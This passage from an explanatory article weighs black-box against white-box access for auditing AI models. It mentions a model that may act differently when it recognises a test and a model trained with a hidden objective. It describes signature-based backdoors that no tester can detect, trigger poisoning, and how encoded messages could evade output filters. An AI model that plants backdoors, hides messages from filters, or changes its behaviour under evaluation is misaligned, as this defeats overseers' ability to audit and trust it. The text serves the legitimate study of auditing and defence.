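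The proof uses two programs, C and D, that share two secret random strings, a and b. Program C returns b if its input is a, and otherwise returns 0. Program D takes another program's code as input, runs that code on a, and returns 1 if the result is b. Anyone who has C's code, however scrambled, can give it to D and get 1. Someone who can only query the programs has to guess a. If a is 100 bits long, each guess has about an 8 × 10⁻³¹ chance of being right, so in practice this person can't tell C from a program that always returns 0.

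Barak and colleagues combine the two into one program and strengthen the result. Anyone with working code for one of the programs they construct can efficiently recover the original source code, but no efficient method that uses only queries can do so, or even guess one particular bit of the source much better than chance. The proof, like most of modern cryptography, assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

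The theorem is about specially built programs, and Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". It refutes the general claim that queries can reveal everything code can, but it doesn't show that a given language model contains anything that queries would miss, or that an auditor with the weights would know how to find it. Access to logits doesn't change the result, because a query in the theorem returns the program's whole output, which could be a list of logits.

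### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to tell any applicant how to change a few bits of an application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

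The backdoor relies on a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone can check the signature. The classifier checks whether certain small details of the application encode a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the classifier without the backdoor.

If nobody can forge signatures efficiently, no efficient tester can find a single application on which the two classifiers differ, even by querying both. A tester who has seen some doctored applications still can't make new ones.

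The definition covers classifiers that return one of two labels, but seeing scores would probably not help a tester detect this backdoor. The company could return the honest classifier's complete scores whenever the signature check fails, so the tester would see the same scores from both classifiers on every input they could find. Backdoors from training on poisoned data are different, because that training can also shift the model's scores on ordinary inputs.

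A tester who can read the weights might notice the signature check. But Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that stay hidden from someone with the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. The proofs assume that certain lattice or graph problems are hard to solve, and they cover two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer, rather than the large networks behind language models. They still show that white-box access doesn't guarantee, in general, that a tester can detect a backdoor.

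A customer can try to disable a backdoor without first detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the trainer prove that it ran the training correctly with properly generated random numbers, which takes much more computing than the training alone. A customer can also add noise to each input to disrupt the trigger, but must know roughly how much the trigger changes an input. A customer could also train the model a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive this.

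#### What poisoning can't hide

An attacker who can only poison the training data is more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that they can't install a trigger rule that is easy to plant but too hard for a defender to reconstruct. The attacker supplies examples of inputs with and without the trigger, and the model learns the rule from them. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the poisoned model won't learn it either.

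Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was an instance of a problem cryptographers consider hard, both stayed at chance.

This doesn't help an auditor who can only query the model, because Kaneko assumes a defender who has the weights, knows the training procedure and already has labelled examples of triggers. The defender can't get those examples from the weights or scores. In practice, they come from red teaming or investigating an incident. The result is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

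### Filters outside the model

Providers often check prompts and replies with a separate filter that has no access to the model's computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) finds "significant computational barriers" to filtering either prompts or replies, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The paper equates such filtering with trying to make a model safe through black-box access alone.

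Encryption roughly illustrates how such a barrier can arise. If a model can decode a message that the filter can't, the text looks random to the filter, which must allow or block it without access to its meaning. A provider can block everything its filter can't decode, but this also blocks some legitimate requests. A filter may also be as capable as the model, or share its internal computation. And a filter that fails against the strongest possible attacker may still stop most real attackers.

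A filter that checks a prompt before the model runs has no token scores to use. A filter on replies could use them, but they measure how likely each token was, not what an encoded message means.

### The argument that black-box audits are not enough

Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about audits without relying on cryptography. They argue that there are so many possible inputs that auditors have to use rules of thumb to choose which ones to test. Without further assumptions, they write, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. This is correct for claims about every input, but assuming that inputs are sampled at random from a known source makes a guarantee possible for claims about an average.

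The auditor's choice of queries can also make results misleading. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the system's answers to pass it without fixing the fault. An auditor can reduce this second problem by keeping the test secret, which doesn't require deeper access.

Black-box methods are also poor at explaining a model's decisions. An auditor can change an input and see how the output changes, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such methods often misidentify causes. The reasons a model gives when asked also tend not to match its actual reasoning. This matters in places such as the European Union, where people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation. Not knowing the cause of a fault also makes it harder to repair. A developer who knows only which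 inputs fail can train the model on those inputs, but the underlying cause may remain.

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access makes up for much of what black-box access lacks. Auditors can use gradients to search for failures, or alter the activations directly, which can expose problems that are hard to reach by changing the text. They can also fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, but they argue that the two approaches find different failures. Gradient methods, for example, often produce strings of nonsense that human testers would never try.

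Their claim that a model's internals can give evidence that a behavior is absent is less secure. Their example is an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. Queries can only provide examples in which it did or didn't. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt. But a classifier can fail because it is too simple to find the information. A capable model will also usually represent the user's politics if the user has stated them, so a classifier that finds them doesn't show whether the model adapts to them.

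The remaining premise is that deeper access doesn't have to lead to leaks. Developers could give auditors de facto white-box access, which keeps the weights from being copied, or let them work on site under confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

Scores weaken only a small part of the case against black-box audits, so it applies to both tiers of black-box access. They speed up the search for failures, but they don't reduce the number of possible inputs, explain a decision or separate the model from its filters.

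#### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game in which its researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

| Teams | Access | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Weights and training data | Yes, all three |
| One | Queries only | No |

This fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but it is weak evidence about weights in particular. The successful teams also had the training data, which is outside-the-box access, so we can't tell from the comparison which kind of access mattered. Also, only one team was limited to queries. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be this team.

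### The argument that black-box access is the necessary minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) ask what minimum access an auditor needs. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design before training and the finished model. Developers can get very different models from the same data, procedure or design, so only the finished model gives direct evidence of how the system behaves. They conclude that every auditor should have black-box access, the weakest form of access to the finished model.

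They also say that testing by queries alone exposes fewer trade secrets and less private data, and lets auditors test situations that have not yet arisen, including before release. The same test works on systems with different designs and still works after the developer changes the design. They add that the method suits software better than people, because an auditor testing a company's human recruiters this way would have to gather them all and give them sample applications, and the recruiters could hide their real preferences.

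Cen and Alur go too far when they add that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. A developer can give auditors a different version from the one customers use, and a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo, an outside evaluator, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cen and Alur themselves list resistance to manipulation as a problem for future work.

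For language models, they call access to log-probabilities "gray-box". But they count reading a hiring algorithm's ratings of applicants as black-box, presumably because the ratings are what the system is built to return.

#### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. They write the requirement as a function g of the system f, so that the system complies if g(f) ≤ 0. The auditor then starts from one of two presumptions:

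- The system complies, unless the evidence shows that g(f) > 0.
- The system doesn't comply, unless the evidence shows that g(f) ≤ 0.

Suppose a hiring tool must select men and women at rates within five percentage points of each other. The auditor submits 1,000 applications from each group, and the tool selects 40% of the men and 37% of the women. The estimated gap is three points, with a standard error of about 2.2, so the true gap could be above or below five. Whether the tool passes on this evidence therefore depends on whether the law presumes compliance or noncompliance. With 20,000 applications from each group, the standard error would fall to about 0.5, and the auditor could show that the gap is below five points.

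The presumption also affects how much the company discloses, because the company gains by releasing as little data as possible when the auditor has to prove a violation, but by releasing more when it has to prove its own compliance. New York City's Local Law 144 requires "statistically significant" bias audits of hiring tools but doesn't specify whether to presume compliance or violation. Cen and Alur point out that if the law presumes compliance, no audit can confirm it with statistical significance, because a test can only reject the presumption. They see no clear need for more than black-box access under this law, since it concerns selection rates, which an auditor can estimate from the tool's decisions.

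Finding no failures in 10,000 queries fits the same scheme, with the burden on the provider, and lets an auditor reject the hypothesis that the failure rate is 0.03% or more. If the requirement is about the worst case, such as that no input may ever produce instructions for a weapon, a single failure shows that the model violates it. But however many queries pass, an auditor can't confirm that the model meets the requirement without testing every input or making assumptions about how the model works.

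Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always sufficient, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. An auditor can often estimate a rate with queries alone, but needs more than queries to rule out a rare failure, explain a decision or judge the developer's intentions.

The risk of a false accusation also grows with the number of requirements an auditor checks. An auditor who checks 20 independent requirements, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of accusing a fully compliant system of at least one violation.

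### Finding out what a classifier's labels mean

Many text classifiers circulate online without documentation and return only "0" or "1", so an auditor may first have to work out what the numbers mean. In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to do this using only the labels the classifier returns.

They take words from WordNet, a dictionary database that links related words, and have a language model write a sentence for each. They send the sentences to the classifier and sort them by the label it returns. They then turn each sentence into a list of numbers, add random noise, turn the result back into text and query the classifier again. The more noise a sentence can take before the label changes in over 30% of its noisy copies, the more typical they consider it. This turns labels into a score, much as Ilyas and colleagues did with noisy images. A classifier that returned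 its confidence would provide a similar measure with far fewer queries.

Finally, a language model proposes short descriptions of the most typical sentences, and another model checks how many of those sentences support each description. The table shows some results for five classifiers whose purpose was known.

| Classifier | Actual label | Description inferred from labels |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Joy | Joy, cheerfulness |
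| Emotion | Fear | Fear, danger |
| Sentiment | Very negative | Theft, fraud |
| Spam | Spam | Irrationality, trustlessness |
| Toxicity | Toxic | Irrationality, harm |
| Jailbreak detection | Jailbreak | Fulfillment, prerequisites |

The method worked well for emotions. Its description for spam was vague, and its description for the jailbreak label, "fulfillment, prerequisites," doesn't reveal that the classifier looks for attempts to break a model's safeguards. The headline figure of 92.24% is the share of newly generated sentences that received the intended label, averaged over the five classifiers, so it doesn't measure whether the descriptions are right. The jailbreak label scored 84% on this measure despite its unhelpful description.

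Du and colleagues also had to add a collection of harmful sentences, because the language model seldom wrote any and the search found too few examples for labels such as "jailbreak". An auditor limited to queries can discover a category only by sending an input that belongs to it.

They then examined an undocumented classifier from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Sentences labelled 0 were mostly critical and those labelled 1 mostly favourable, so they inferred that it measures sentiment. This is plausible, but the supporting comparison is close. The label 0 sentences had a similarity of 0.36 to the known sentiment classifier's "very negative" label and 0.31 to the spam classifier's "not spam" label. There is also no documentation to check the inference against. The method recovers only what usually produces a label, so it would miss a rare exception such as a backdoor.

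### What evaluators can expect under the EU Code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models. Charnock and colleagues say the code doesn't define what "appropriate" means in practice, beyond allowing for best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. They also warn that following best practice or the state of the art doesn't necessarily satisfy the code.

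Some of the requirements they describe are more specific:

- For monitoring after release, evaluators should get the versions of a model with the fewest safety measures, together with the model's reasoning.
- Evaluation teams should receive the system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results, where these are appropriate to the risk and the method.
- At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

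Practice has fallen well short of the last of these. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Charnock and colleagues cite no clause that mentions logits or log-probabilities. They place log-probabilities in the second of their three access levels, the state of the art, because companies have provided them before, as OpenAI did in 2023. On this reading, state-of-the-art access for evaluators includes something that ordinary customers of some models already had, and that OpenAI and Google no longer give customers of their newest models.

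Only the third level explicitly lists raw logits, along with activations and gradients. This matters little for an evaluator who already receives log-probabilities for every token, but more for one who receives only the top few.

Scores call for caution mainly because an evaluator could use them to work out a model's hidden dimension, as Carlini and colleagues did. Charnock and colleagues think confidentiality agreements and controlled interfaces can contain this risk, and that companies could offer the second level now. The third level was still largely hypothetical when they wrote in January 2026, because no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.
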